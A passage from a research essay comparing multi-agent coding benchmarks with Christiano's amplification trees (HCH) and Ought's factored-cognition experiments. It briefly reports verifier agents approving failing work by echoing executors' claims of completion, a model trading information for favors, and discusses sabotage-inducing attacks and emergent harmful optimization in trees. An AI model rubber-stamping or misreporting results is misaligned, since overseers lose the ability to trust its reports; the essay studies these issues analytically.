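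But taking turns did not make the team better than one agent. On the 14 pairs whose features overlapped most, the team and the single agent each solved five. The team failed most often because the second agent broke the first agent's feature while adding its own. The developers then had the first agent leave a small test that the second agent had to keep passing. This raised the team's score from five to eight, but on another 14 pairs, where no such breakage had occurred, the score fell from nine to eight.

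These samples are tiny, but the mechanism is plausible. A test conveys the first agent's information in a form that the second agent can't misread or lose. This approach is slower because only one agent works at a time.

### Claude Opus 4.6 with enforced rules

*RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested a more elaborate structure, in which agents propose rules when their work runs into trouble. For example, after several failures at the points where their code connects, they might propose requiring a review and a fresh test for any change to a shared function. If the rule passes a check and is approved, the software enforces it and can block a change that hasn't been reviewed.

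Du and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 in three setups on 47 CooperBench pairs. One agent solved 26 pairs, two agents in the benchmark's official peer setup solved 13, and two agents in Relic solved 28. The table lists the peer results from all these tests.

| Model | Pairs | Setup for the two peers | One agent | Two peers | Share of solo successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 652 | Messages only | 48% | 28% | 42% |
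| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 652 | Messages only | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50 | Messages only | 48% | 26% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 652 | Shared code through Git | 56% | 50% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47 | Official peer setup | 55% | 28% | 50% |

In the simpler setups, the newer models did not lose a smaller share than the older ones, so better models did not coordinate better on their own. Dividing the work does not make the loss inevitable, because Relic's agents had the same model and the same split and did about as well as one agent. The difference seems to have come from the structure around the agents.

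The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. With 47 pairs, the true loss for Claude Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from about 15% to 70%, treating the two sets of runs as independent. Relic's lead of two pairs over the single agent is not statistically significant. Nobody seems to have run GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the newer setups, so it is unclear whether shared code and enforced rules would have helped the older models just as much or whether the newer models are better at using them.

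It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the learned rules. In Relic, the agents review each other's work, test the combined version and submit one joint solution, which the peers in the original benchmark could not do. Du and colleagues did not run CooperBench with those features but without the rules.

They did test the rules on their own in a separate experiment on ten larger software projects, using GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Across the three models, teams with the rules fully met 19.8% of the projects' requirements, compared with 14.1% for similar teams without them. In another test, new agents passed 25.4% of the test cases when they inherited no rules, 34.6% when they received the rules as text, and 41.2% when their software also enforced the rules. The advantage of enforcement over text could be as small as one percentage point or as large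 as sixteen. Still, we would expect such an advantage if agents often know what they should do but fail to do it.

### The models behind 59.1%, 74.4% and 79.1%

Du and colleagues also report that Relic solved 79.1% of the full benchmark, compared with 74.4% for a lead-and-member team and 59.1% for two peers. But Relic ran on Claude Opus 4.6, while the other two scores come from the GPT-5.5 runs that the benchmark's developers had released.

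All three scores also leave out 183 of the 652 pairs, which Du and colleagues judged broken. In one case, the hidden tests accepted only an error message with the exact words "Editing failed", which the task description never mentioned. In another, an option was named "compress" in the description and "compression" in the tests. The table shows the effect of the exclusion. The middle column covers the 616 pairs for which Relic had an official result.

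| Setup | Model | Before exclusion | After exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two peers with Git | GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 59.1% |
| One agent | GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 66.3% |
| Lead and member | GPT-5.5 | 63.5% | 74.4% |
| Relic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.0% | 79.1% |

Relic is ahead of the lead-and-member team only after the exclusion. Many of the complaints about the tests look fair, but Du and colleagues audited them while Relic was running and counted some merely ambiguous descriptions as broken. The exclusion was bound to favor Relic, which had solved 21 of the excluded pairs (39 had no result), while the other team had solved 54.

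The comparison within GPT-5.5 is sounder because the broken pairs hardly affect the size of the gap. Two peers lost 9% of the single agent's successes on all 652 pairs and 11% with the broken pairs excluded.

### Thirteen models with enforced roles

CooperBench gives both agents the same kind of job, whereas *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives three agents different jobs and uses the computer's access controls to keep their roles separate. A planner reads the full requirements but can't touch the code. An executor writes the code but sees only a short brief and whatever the planner sends. A verifier reads the requirements and the executor's evidence, then approves or rejects the result. For comparison, a single agent with full access does the same tasks.

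The leaderboard covers 13 models on 90 tasks. Several models that scored low alone gained a lot from working in a team, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 (20 points), Claude Haiku 4.5 (17) and GPT-5.4 (16). Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model, rose only from 35.6% to 37.8%. GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemma 4 31B, which also did comparatively well alone, lost four and six points respectively.

The lowest-scoring models were exceptions to this pattern. The Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20b scored below 18% alone and did even worse in teams, mostly because they misused their tools or ran out of context. Solo scores also did not reliably match general ability, since GPT-5.4 was among the weaker models here and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini was among the stronger ones.

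A closer look at Gemini 3 Flash on 155 tasks showed a similar pattern. Teams scored 16 points higher than a single agent on the 20% of tasks where the single agent did worst, and 7 to 10 points lower on the 60% where it did best. Chance probably accounts for some of this, as with other evidence for capability saturation.

In the records, verifiers approved 49% of the submissions that failed the automatic tests, or 22% if a missing verdict counts as a rejection. Some approved the work without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim that it had finished. Removing the verifier raised Gemini 3 Flash's average score by 5.5 points. Information also got lost between the planner and the executor. In a sample of 15 tasks, the planners' messages contained 79% of the crucial terms in the requirements, but only 24% appeared in the executors' work. An executor can follow an instruction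 without repeating its wording, so the true loss was probably smaller.

### Three generations of the same size

*AsynCodeBench* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether the agents' pieces of code worked together. Its 19 tasks contain 52 dependencies, places where one agent's code relies on another's, for example by calling a function the other agent has to write. A program checks each dependency in the combined code. Ten open-weight models each worked alone and in four kinds of team, some of which had a manager.

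Six of the ten models passed more tests in their best team than alone, by 8 to 23 percentage points. The other four did worse even in their best team. Among those four, Qwen3.8-27B fell from 93.6% alone to 86.7%, and DeepSeek-V4 fell from 93.6% to 89.9%. Using each model's best result from four teams biases the comparison in favor of teamwork, so these losses are hard to dismiss.

Three of the models are from successive generations of Qwen, each with a nominal size of 27 billion parameters. Of the comparisons in the coding benchmarks, this one is the closest to a clean comparison over time. The last column of the table is for teams whose manager could repair the combined code.

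| Model | Tests passed, one agent | Dependencies satisfied, one agent | Dependencies satisfied, team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.1% | 12.3% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 57.4% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 93.6% | 77.2% | 64.9% |

From Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.6, the team improved more than the single agent did. From Qwen3.6 to Qwen3.8, the single agent improved by 40 points and the team by less than two, which left Qwen3.8's team 12 points behind the single agent. With only 19 tasks, that gap is little more than two tasks. Qwen3.8 may also have seen some of these public codebases in training, which could help an agent that does the whole job more than one that does part of it.

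Teams can score well on ordinary tests despite such failures. In teams whose manager could only read the code, the models passed 48.0% of the tests on average but satisfied only 18.8% of the dependencies. In 26 of 190 runs, a team passed at least 80% of the tests without satisfying any dependencies.

### How much structure the newer models need

If structure can remove most of the loss, do stronger models need less structure? Ren, Bai and colleagues had teams build web applications from scratch under ten forms of organization in *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (July 2026). Some teams passed the work down a line of specialists, some had a project manager, and in others two groups competed. Each team had up to three rounds to improve its application. The table shows the range of best scores across the ten forms for one project, an instant-messaging service.

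| Model | Worst form | Best form |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72 | 97 |
| GLM-5.2 | 64 | 92 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 | 89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43 | 90 |

Team organization affected the scores of the two highest-scoring models least, which is some evidence that better models coordinate better. But each figure comes from a single run, and scores near 100 have little room to vary. No agent built the application alone for comparison, so the size of any coordination gap is unknown.

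There appear to be no published CooperBench results for GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models, so it is unknown whether pairs of them still lose as much performance when they can only exchange messages.

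## What an amplification tree assumes that a prompted agent team lacks

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 solved half as many CooperBench tasks as one copy did alone. Part of that loss is irrelevant to HCH, because the copies were editing the same program at once and a tree of question-answerers has no program to edit. But agents in the same benchmark also used a wrong default value after a teammate had stated the right one, and a person combining sub-answers could make that mistake too. Before using team results as evidence about amplification trees, we need to know which team failures a tree would avoid.

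### A billion helpers

Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, sets no limit on how many copies may work on a question. In the discussion below the essay, a reader asked what a limited version could do if each person had one day and could ask ten questions, and the tree was ten levels deep. Such a tree holds 1 + 10 + … + 10^9 people, or about 1.1 billion, who would do about three million years of work in total. Christiano guessed that they could get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if they could pass each other references to stored material, but added that most people were less optimistic. The reader objected that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

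With a billion helpers, a person who doubts an answer can have fresh copies work it out again, and duplicated work does no harm. By comparison, Anthropic's search for enzymes used about 950 agents. But more helpers would not have solved the problem of the tram and the missing bridge. Nobody knew that two branches had assumed different routes, so nobody had a reason to ask for more work.

Unlimited helpers also make it possible for everyone to pass the question on unchanged, so that the tree grows forever and nobody does any work. A deadline would cut this short. People can avoid it by answering whatever they can and splitting the rest into simpler questions. Christiano conceded that if the questions don't get simpler, the definition of HCH doesn't determine the answer. For example, every copy might give the same hypnotic answer because it received that answer from the copies below and was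 hypnotized by it.

Anyone who builds a tree has to limit it. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the research organization Ought, describes workers who each have 15 minutes and a fixed allowance of further calls. A worker who asks a sub-question decides how much of the allowance to give it and gets back any unused calls. Workers can therefore delegate badly in another way, by giving the hardest sub-question too few calls.

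A person in a tree can also choose not to split a question. CooperBench made two agents share jobs that one agent could often do alone, and a tree could avoid the loss from sharing by not splitting those jobs. The benchmark's results are more relevant to questions too big for one person, which trees are meant for.

### The same person at every node

The nodes in HCH differ only in the question they receive. None has a role such as tester or project manager, so a node can't pick the wrong specialist or step outside a role. Nodes also have no tasks of their own that would give them a reason to trade information for favors, as o3 did in the game where helping had no downside.

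However, identical answerers can all fail in the same way. Alex Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide to Christiano's research that Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account, separates two problems. "Reliability amplification" means combining answerers that are sometimes wrong by chance. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. "Security amplification" deals with questions that make an answerer fail every time. If every copy gets the same one in five questions wrong, a majority vote is still right only 80% of the time, however many copies vote.

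In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano illustrates the second problem with a clever argument that would persuade him to sabotage the group's work. Ten copies of him would all be persuaded by the same argument. An agent team's developer can reduce such shared errors by mixing models from different companies, which HCH excludes by definition.

### Questions down, answers up

In the simplest kind of tree, a node receives a question, returns an answer and has no other contact with the node above. Nodes on separate branches never talk, so they can't mislead each other in a long conversation. But a node also can't ask what its question meant. The page agent in the gift-card shop could have asked whether balances were in dollars or cents. A node in a simple tree would have to guess, or reply that the answer depends on the unit and rely on the person above to ask again.

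Christiano later adopted a less restrictive version called "strong HCH". As Zhu describes it, people in this version can also communicate directly and share an external memory. Zhu gives the example of people who don't know calculus but have to work out how to build a rocket. This looks very hard for the simple tree, because nobody has time to learn enough. In strong HCH, knowledge could build up in the shared memory while each person did a small job. Zhu was still unsure how this would work in detail.

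So the version with the best chance of solving hard problems is also the one most like an agent team. Ought proposes a way to get some of the benefits without the usual trouble with shared files. Workers can pass on a pointer, a short label for a long text or list, and open it only if they need to. They can also send follow-up questions to an earlier worker, but each message creates a new version of that worker and leaves the old one unchanged, so nobody can overwrite something that another branch is using. Each worker also needs only one instruction, to return whatever would most help whoever asked. If workers could change data that distant branches relied on, they could no longer work out what to do from that instruction.

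Some team failures could still occur in an amplification tree. Nobody can save a human worker's state of mind and resume it later, so Ought suggests having different people handle successive messages, with written notes to connect them. The notes may leave out what the next person needs, as an agent's summary of its earlier work can. In another of Ought's designs, any answer can be revised. When one changes, the software marks the answers that depended on it as stale, and somebody has to check them again.

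### A careful person, or a model in that person's place

The hope for HCH depends on the person in it being prudent and wise. Christiano lists three versions that someone could build. One uses a model's prediction of what the person would say, another uses a system trained to maximize the person's approval, and the third uses a betting market on the person's answer. None can be more capable than the model, the trained system or the traders behind it. Christiano also expected that a more guarded person would make the system less capable but more likely to reflect that person's interests.

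Evidence that language models ignore their teammates is therefore not direct evidence about careful people, but it is relevant to any tree that uses models in their place, unless the models imitate people very closely. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that models could do this safely. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), he argues that imitating something exactly is harder than outperforming it. For example, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pen and paper. He adds that a model that could imitate people well enough to preserve their good sense, even inside a strange bureaucracy, might already be dangerously powerful.

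In replies inserted into the same text, Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and proposed other safeguards. A smarter overseer would inspect the weaker model's reasoning, and researchers would search for situations where the model behaved badly. These safeguards require much more than prompting a general-purpose model to act as a team member.

### Nodes that practice their job

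In Christiano and colleagues' scheme, the training questions must include the sub-questions that arise along the way as well as the questions people ultimately care about, so a node is trained on the kind of question it will receive. If the expert always means dollars when asking about a price, the model can learn that convention from thousands of examples. In their small test problems, the program standing in for the expert also returned a question mark whenever the sub-answers were inconsistent or inconclusive. Many agent teams could benefit from a similar signal.

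But the training has no outside measure of success, so the models learn the expert's way of splitting questions along with its flaws. If the expert regularly leaves out an important fact, the models will too. A developer who trains a coding team can reward it when the combined program passes its tests, so a missing fact that breaks the program lowers the reward. Training could therefore remove more coordination failures from an agent team than from an amplification tree.

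The trained version also never runs a large tree. The published test problems needed only three to ten model calls per question in each round. The closest match among agent teams is an orchestrator with several helpers that can't talk to each other. Large numbers of calls come only from repeating the rounds, because each new model learns from answers that the previous one helped to produce. Mistakes can also build up over these rounds, even though no team has more than a few members.

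### An answer to trust

Most agent-team benchmarks measure whether the work passes its tests. Christiano proposed HCH as a way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", and an answer can score well on a test without reflecting that judgment. Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to check that the program solves the cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as making the computer's memory send out cellphone signals.

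Dividing the work can cause this kind of failure even if every member means well. In an example from Zhu, somebody wants to increase YouTube's revenue, and one group suggests raising the number of views. A second group, which doesn't know that the goal is revenue, meets its target by counting each view three times, which doesn't increase revenue.

Conversely, a tree might score lower than a single agent and still be worth having. A person may translate French well without being able to explain how, so the translation gets worse if no node sees a whole sentence. After enough rounds, the tree may only be able to advise the user to consult a dictionary. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano accepts this loss because small questions give less opportunity to manipulate the person answering. The loss would count as a failure under the coordination gap. Christiano can't ignore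 the gap, though, because Zhu describes the goal as AI assistants that can compete with ones built without such precautions.

### Sorting the failures

The table sorts the failures seen in agent teams by whether they could occur in the simplest tree, where each node gets one question and returns one answer.

| Failure in agent teams | Possible in a simple tree? | What it would look like |
|---|---|---|
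| Merge conflicts, overwritten files | No | Nodes share no files |
| Restarted conversations | No | Each node answers once |
| Choosing the wrong specialist, leaving a role | No | Every node is the same answerer |
| Drifting off the task in a long discussion | Partly | Nodes can't distract each other, but one may answer an easier question than the one it received |
| Agreeing too early | Partly | Nodes can't talk each other into a mistake, but copies may make the same one |
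| Duplicated work | Yes | Many branches answer the same question |
| Badly chosen sub-questions | Yes | Nobody asks whether the branches assume the same route |
| Missing context | Yes | A sub-question omits the rule about shipping |
| Not asking for clarification | Yes | A node has no way to question the one above it |
| Ignored input | Yes | A person combines the replies without using the one that mattered |
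| Poor checking | Yes | A person accepts a plausible but wrong reply |
| Nobody checking the whole | Yes | The person at the top sees only a few short replies |

Strong HCH would make most of the impossible failures possible again. Shared memory brings back conflicting changes, and direct communication brings back long discussions.

How much of the evidence applies to amplification trees depends on the study. In the Berkeley taxonomy, lost histories, restarted conversations and disobeyed roles make up only 6.5% of failures. Most of the rest could happen in a tree, but many of those could also happen to an agent working alone, so they aren't evidence against dividing questions. In the CooperBench conversations that Khatua and colleagues read by hand, the most common failure was an agent carrying on as if its partner's work did not exist, which has a close counterpart in a tree. The next most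 common was broken promises, which have no counterpart in a simple tree because its nodes make no agreements about future work.

### The case that the evidence transfers

Critics of HCH expect a tree of imitated people to have the weaknesses of a human bureaucracy, even if everyone means well. They accept that some work divides well, as on a production line, but people chose those divisions after long experience with the product. A tree for supervising AI would have to divide almost every problem it met, and a single part that doesn't divide well could spoil the whole answer.

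The CooperBench losses strengthen this argument because the agents were copies of one model and had no conflicting interests. Such conflicts can't be the only reason divided work fails.

A large tree may also spread some mistakes more readily than others. Suppose a striking but false claim appears at the bottom of a ten-level tree, and each person above has a 90% chance of passing it on. It reaches the top 39% of the time (0.9^9). A duller mistake that people pass on half the time reaches the top only 0.2% of the time. With a billion people at work, striking false claims will appear often even if each person rarely makes one. Christiano recognized this danger in *Universality and security amplification* and warned that ideas spreading through the group could come to pursue ends of their own. He thought the problem could probably be solved but lacked the tools to analyze it.

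Yudkowsky's main objection is that if a large group can understand something that none of its members understands, the members' good intentions can't guide what the group does with that understanding. He adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who knows only English follows written rules for arranging Chinese symbols, and the room as a whole answers questions in Chinese. The person couldn't even influence which dish the room ordered at a restaurant.

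Yudkowsky imagines workers who know only arithmetic and each work for a single day, which is long enough to learn algebra. Together they have to invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives without writing them all out. No everyday comparison explains the method well enough for someone to design with it, so no worker could grasp it in time. Either the group fails, or its members carry out the steps of a larger program they don't understand, with no guarantee that the program is aligned with their aims.

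Christiano replied that a lack of overview doesn't by itself make a system harmful, and that harm comes from particular kinds of optimization. The plan is to start with weak agents that don't optimize in those ways, combine them without introducing harmful optimization, and repeat. But Christiano agreed that well-meaning agents can carry out a harmful process together. The remaining disagreement was about how far thinking can be divided, which Christiano hoped to settle with experiments on simple tasks.

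The study in which agents wrote a program for treating sepsis supports Yudkowsky only in part. The group's work fell short of its members' own standards, but each member could understand the entire program, which is why adding a safety lead helped. In Yudkowsky's example, no worker could serve as that lead, because none of them can understand the finished design. The fix that worked best for agent teams may therefore be unavailable for the problems that most need an amplification tree.

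### How far the replies go

A defender of amplification can answer that failures among weak answerers prove little about strong ones. Zhu reports Christiano's view that reasoners above some threshold can work out arbitrarily complex things if they reflect for long enough. Most humans may be above it, while chimpanzees are below. Zhu supports this with a calculation about Fermat's last theorem, a statement about whole numbers that took mathematicians over 350 years to prove. Suppose someone with an IQ of 180 could prove it from arithmetic alone in 2,000 years, and each step down of 20 points makes progress a hundred times slower. Someone with an IQ of 120 would then need

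2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2 billion years.

The calculation is circular because it assumes that a less able person eventually completes every step. It also describes one mind with two billion years of memories, whereas a tree has to preserve its progress in notes that a newcomer can understand in a day.

On the split puzzles, though, better models lost much less, which fits the idea of a threshold. The coding results fit it less well, because Claude Opus 4.6 is a strong model and its pairs still did badly on CooperBench. The defender would have to say that a model that does a job well may still be unable to divide it. This is plausible, but it also means that stronger nodes might not be enough.

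Another reply is that HCH is an ideal limit, not a design for a working system. No experiment with a finite team can then refute a claim about the infinite tree, but a developer also can't use the ideal to show that a particular finite tree is trustworthy. The gap between the ideal and real systems is wider still because, as Zhu notes, no model produced in training ever thinks like an HCH. Zhu also admits to being confused about the sense in which an HCH would approve of the model's thinking. Agent teams therefore provide weak evidence about HCH and better evidence about the step in which a few copies of a model work together.

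For that step, Christiano and colleagues need only a small improvement over a single copy, so the relevant measure is that improvement, not the coordination gap. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, centralized teams did much better than a single agent on financial questions, but every kind of team did worse on the Minecraft tasks. A human expert who noticed such losses could stop splitting those tasks, but might not notice them on questions that nobody can check.

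Defenders can also argue that training would remove the faults that remain after prompting. This is a good argument when the fault is a habit. A few extra rules brought some improvement on the split puzzles, and training might make that kind of improvement permanent. A developer also has to design good rules only once for a tree of copies, while a company has to teach every new employee. But somebody must know which habits to train. If a sub-question omits a fact whose importance nobody has noticed, the expert's example won't teach the model to include it.

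### Teams may have the easier job

The differences so far have mostly favored the tree, but agent teams may look better than trees because their members can see more of the problem. Any agent in the gift-card team can open the shop's files to look for details the orchestrator forgot to mention. In CooperBench, sharing code removed most of the loss seen in pairs of GPT-5.5 agents that could only exchange messages. A node in a simple tree has less information than an agent limited to messages, because it can't reply with a question. If the coding teams succeeded because they shared files, their success gives little reason for optimism about trees.

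Some amplification trees share context. In the design by Christiano and colleagues, every copy of the answering model reads all the facts of a problem, such as the full list of connections in a network, and only the expert works from small excerpts. Each copy has the facts but isn't told why a question is being asked. Ought suggests adding a command that shows a worker the record of questions and answers so far, possibly including those further up the tree. A worker unsure which unit of measurement to use could then look up what the answer was for. However, Ought warns that understanding a huge record in small pieces may be as hard as the original problem.

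More context also weakens a protection that Christiano wanted from the tree. An attack, in *Universality and security amplification*, is a message that makes a person stop cooperating, such as the argument for sabotage. Christiano hopes that even the simplest attack is fairly complex, so that a group can break every question into pieces too simple to contain one. The complexity of a question Q is

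k(Q) = −log μ(Q),

where μ(Q) is the probability that Q would come up if a person invented questions at random, sometimes by taking a piece of another question. "When did this happen?" is simple in this sense because it could be part of a question about the causes of the Great Depression, the effects of the Spanish flu or thousands of other things.

If each question splits into N pieces, a piece is certain to be simpler than the original when the original makes up at most 1/(2N) of the total probability of all the questions the piece could have come from. With 16 pieces, that share is 1/32, so each piece has to leave out about five bits of information about the original question. Christiano was sure that a better definition would replace this one, but the conflict doesn't depend on the exact formula. When an orchestrator tells a worker what its part is for, a mistake like the one with the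 shipping rule becomes less likely, but in a tree built for security, the same explanation could make the question complex enough to carry an attack.

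## Experiments closer to an amplification tree

Agent teams are an imperfect substitute for a question tree, but some experiments come closer. Their nodes were people, models trained on a tree's answers, or language models prompted to split a question and answer the parts in separate contexts. Few of these experiments varied the strength of the answerers while keeping the tree the same, which is necessary to show whether coordination failures shrink as models improve.

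### Ninety seconds per question

Ought (2018) built a web app called Mosaic to test factored cognition, its term for solving a hard problem by splitting it into small pieces that people can handle without seeing the rest. Participants saw one question at a time and could answer it or send sub-questions to others. Most of the top-level questions came from the reading section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Groups of seven to ten people from OpenAI and similar organizations worked on them over seven one-hour sessions, usually with 90 seconds per question.

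A reading question that takes one person five to ten minutes took a tree at least one or two hours, so the groups finished only a few. Ought believed the groups could have solved many or all of the questions with more time, and judged factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also suspected the sessions had not yet reached the difficult part. Even simple rules remained unsettled, such as whether to hand back unused time from a sub-question.

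Ought concluded that later designs should limit how many characters people could read and write, because a 90-second limit made them rush. It also decided to add "oracles", people who had all the background and no time limit. Oracles answered the sub-questions that were easy to split, so that the other participants could spend their time on the doubtful ones.

A second project tested handovers in a line instead of a tree. As Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving math problems by relay*, 103 volunteer programmers worked on math puzzles in ten-minute turns, each passing shared notes and code to a new player. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The relay players spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, and solved four.

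The longest chain had 41 players. One line of its code set the first digit of a number incorrectly, and the mistake remained at the end because players couldn't understand the program well enough in ten minutes to find it. One participant recalled spending whole turns reading a ten-page document, and made the most progress when earlier players had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

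Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay is probably less efficient when the players are inexperienced. They spread the players thinly over the puzzles, and 15 of the 40 puzzles never had a chain of more than five people. The players also differed greatly in skill, and some could not have solved the puzzles alone. Ought therefore couldn't tell how many of the failures came from dividing the work. A solo score for each player would have helped to separate those failures from the ones caused by lack of skill, and would also have shown whether chains of better programmers lost less by dividing the work.

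### Judging an argument without reading the text

In 2019 Ought switched from dividing up a task to dividing up the work of checking someone else's answer. *What we do and why* (2019) explains that interesting tasks had needed enormous trees, and that checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku.

In these experiments, a judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a music review, but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One was honest and the other tried to mislead the judge, though neither could lie about what a quotation said. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question went to a new judge, who also had to choose between an honest and a misleading answer.

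These trees grew very large too. One ran for more than two months, with 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and never produced an answer. After that, Ought had the experts agree on a single branch to explore. It conceded that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

A later experiment used much smaller trees. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) had an expert read a Roger Ebert film review and write a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from sub-claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations that might undermine it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold. A claim passed only if every step did. The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgments.

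Judges who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance. With the full argument, they accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true, but they rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. This result overstates the judges' accuracy, because Ought chose the threshold for accepting a claim after seeing the data. With another reasonable threshold, only 60% of the accepted claims were true, compared with about half of all claims. Arguments with sub-claims did not clearly do better than arguments that went straight from quotations to the claim.

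One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant that they were immature adults. The rest of the review made their age clear (one had graduated from college, for example), but the second expert couldn't fit this scattered evidence into a short quotation. As with the tram and the missing bridge, the information existed but no single judge saw enough of it. Ought examined nine false claims that the judges accepted, and in eight the judges hadn't noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing.

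The judges disagreed widely about the same steps. Better judges might have agreed more, but Ought suspected that its instructions were unclear, and it didn't compare stronger judges with weaker ones.

Ought ended these experiments at the end of 2019 and turned to Elicit, a research assistant that runs on language models and is now a separate company. Ought wrote in 2022 that when an experiment failed, it was hard to tell whether the method was at fault or the task was a poor test of it. It also said the findings had "seemed brittle" and unlikely to hold up in real use. These criticisms apply more to the experiments than to factored cognition, which Ought continued to pursue with language models.

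### Learning without the right answers

The models that Christiano and colleagues trained in 2018 were tiny by today's standards, and their five test problems were puzzles that a short program can solve. In one, a rule σ sends each of 64 numbers to another, and the model X has to work out where a number x ends up after many steps. A program played the human expert and split the question in half. For twenty steps, it used

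σ^20(x) = σ^10(σ^10(x)).

It asked X where x lands after ten steps, then asked where that number lands after ten more. The other problems included finding the shortest path through a network and evaluating a variable defined in terms of others.

X learned from answers that the system assembled from X's own earlier answers. Only the most basic questions, such as where x goes in one step, came with guaranteed correct replies. Nobody gave X the correct answers to harder questions, such as where x lands after twenty steps. X still learned all five problems almost as quickly as a model trained on the right answers, using about twice as much computation per question. The splitting program had to demonstrate its method only 6,000 to 24,000 times per problem, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of examples.

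During each training run, the answerers get stronger while the way of splitting problems stays the same. As X improves, so do the answers the system assembles from its replies. Once X is reliable at ten steps, the assembled answer for twenty steps is almost as reliable. It is slightly worse because several replies have to be right at once. In these problems, better answerers removed nearly all of the loss from dividing the work.

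But the splitting was perfect by design, and each sub-question contained everything needed to answer it. Christiano and colleagues point out that their results don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn to imitate messier ways of splitting. OpenAI planned to replace the program with people later.

In 2019, Ought reported an early attempt to teach a language model to break questions into steps. It trained GPT-2 on questions that people had broken down, such as estimating the number of cells in a frog by dividing the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. GPT-2's steps matched people's only 15% of the time. A system built around GPT-2 correctly answered about 30% of a set of questions that required several web searches.

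More recent work trains models that keep using the tree after training, whereas X ended up answering everything directly. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that can pause, open a fresh context for a sub-problem and get back only the answer. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared such models with models that had the whole calculation in context. The full-context models did equally well on problems like those in training once they had enough examples, but their accuracy collapsed on problems only modestly longer, while the recursive models remained accurate.

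The full view had allowed the models to learn shortcuts. For instance, if an intermediate result happened to equal the final answer throughout training, a model could learn to copy it instead of doing the calculation. A model that sees only its own sub-problem can't do this. Isolation caused the mistake with the gift cards and shipping, but it can also prevent mistakes if the sub-question contains everything that matters, as in Yang and colleagues' theory. The experiment varied what the models could see but did not vary how capable they were.

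### One recursive scaffold, two models

Even a weak model can do better when prompted to work in pieces. When the research group EleutherAI gave GPT-3 nested arithmetic problems, the model solved 66% of the simplest ones in separate steps and 15% directly. Ought later had its developers split each question and language models answer the parts. To find out whether a medical trial was double-blind, for example, the developers would split the question until a model only had to decide whether one paragraph mentioned a placebo. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), developers compared each step's output with known answers and rewrote the steps that failed.

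In newer systems the model chooses the splits itself. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store a long text in a programming environment and give the top model only basic facts about it, such as its length and how it begins. The model writes code that cuts the text into pieces, sends questions about the pieces to other model instances and stores their answers. The code can do this in a loop, so a few lines may produce thousands of sub-questions. As with the pointers in Ought's design, the top model can pass on text it has never read.

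Zhang and colleagues ran this scaffold on GPT-5 and on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model, with and without the ability to ask sub-questions. Either way, the models could use code to search the text, so the difference in scores shows what the sub-questions added. The table gives the scores out of 100.

| Task | GPT-5, without → with sub-questions | Qwen3-Coder, without → with sub-questions |
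|---|---|---|
| Questions about a codebase | 58.0 → 62.0 | 66.0 → 56.0 |
| Research across 1,000 documents | 88.0 → 91.3 | 46.0 → 44.7 |
| Labeling and counting the entries in a long list | 36.0 → 56.0 | 43.5 → 48.0 |
| Finding pairs of entries that meet a condition | 43.9 → 58.0 | 17.3 → 23.1 |

GPT-5 gained about ten points on average and Qwen3-Coder gained nothing. When the sub-questions could be split again, GPT-5's average rose a little further, while Qwen3-Coder's fell slightly. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Qwen3-Coder's frequent errors in writing code, which can ruin a node's answer and everything above that depends on it.

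On this evidence the stronger model splits better and gains more, which favors the optimists. But the two models come from different companies and are not successive generations, and some tasks had as few as 20 questions. GPT-5 also sent its sub-questions to the smaller GPT-5-mini, whereas Qwen3-Coder sent them to copies of itself, so GPT-5's advantage could come from better splitting, better combining or better answers from GPT-5-mini. The size of the advantage depends on the baseline too, because both systems gained exactly 12 points on the counting task when measured against a plain model that reads the whole list at once. We can't tell from the scores whether the stronger model split less often.

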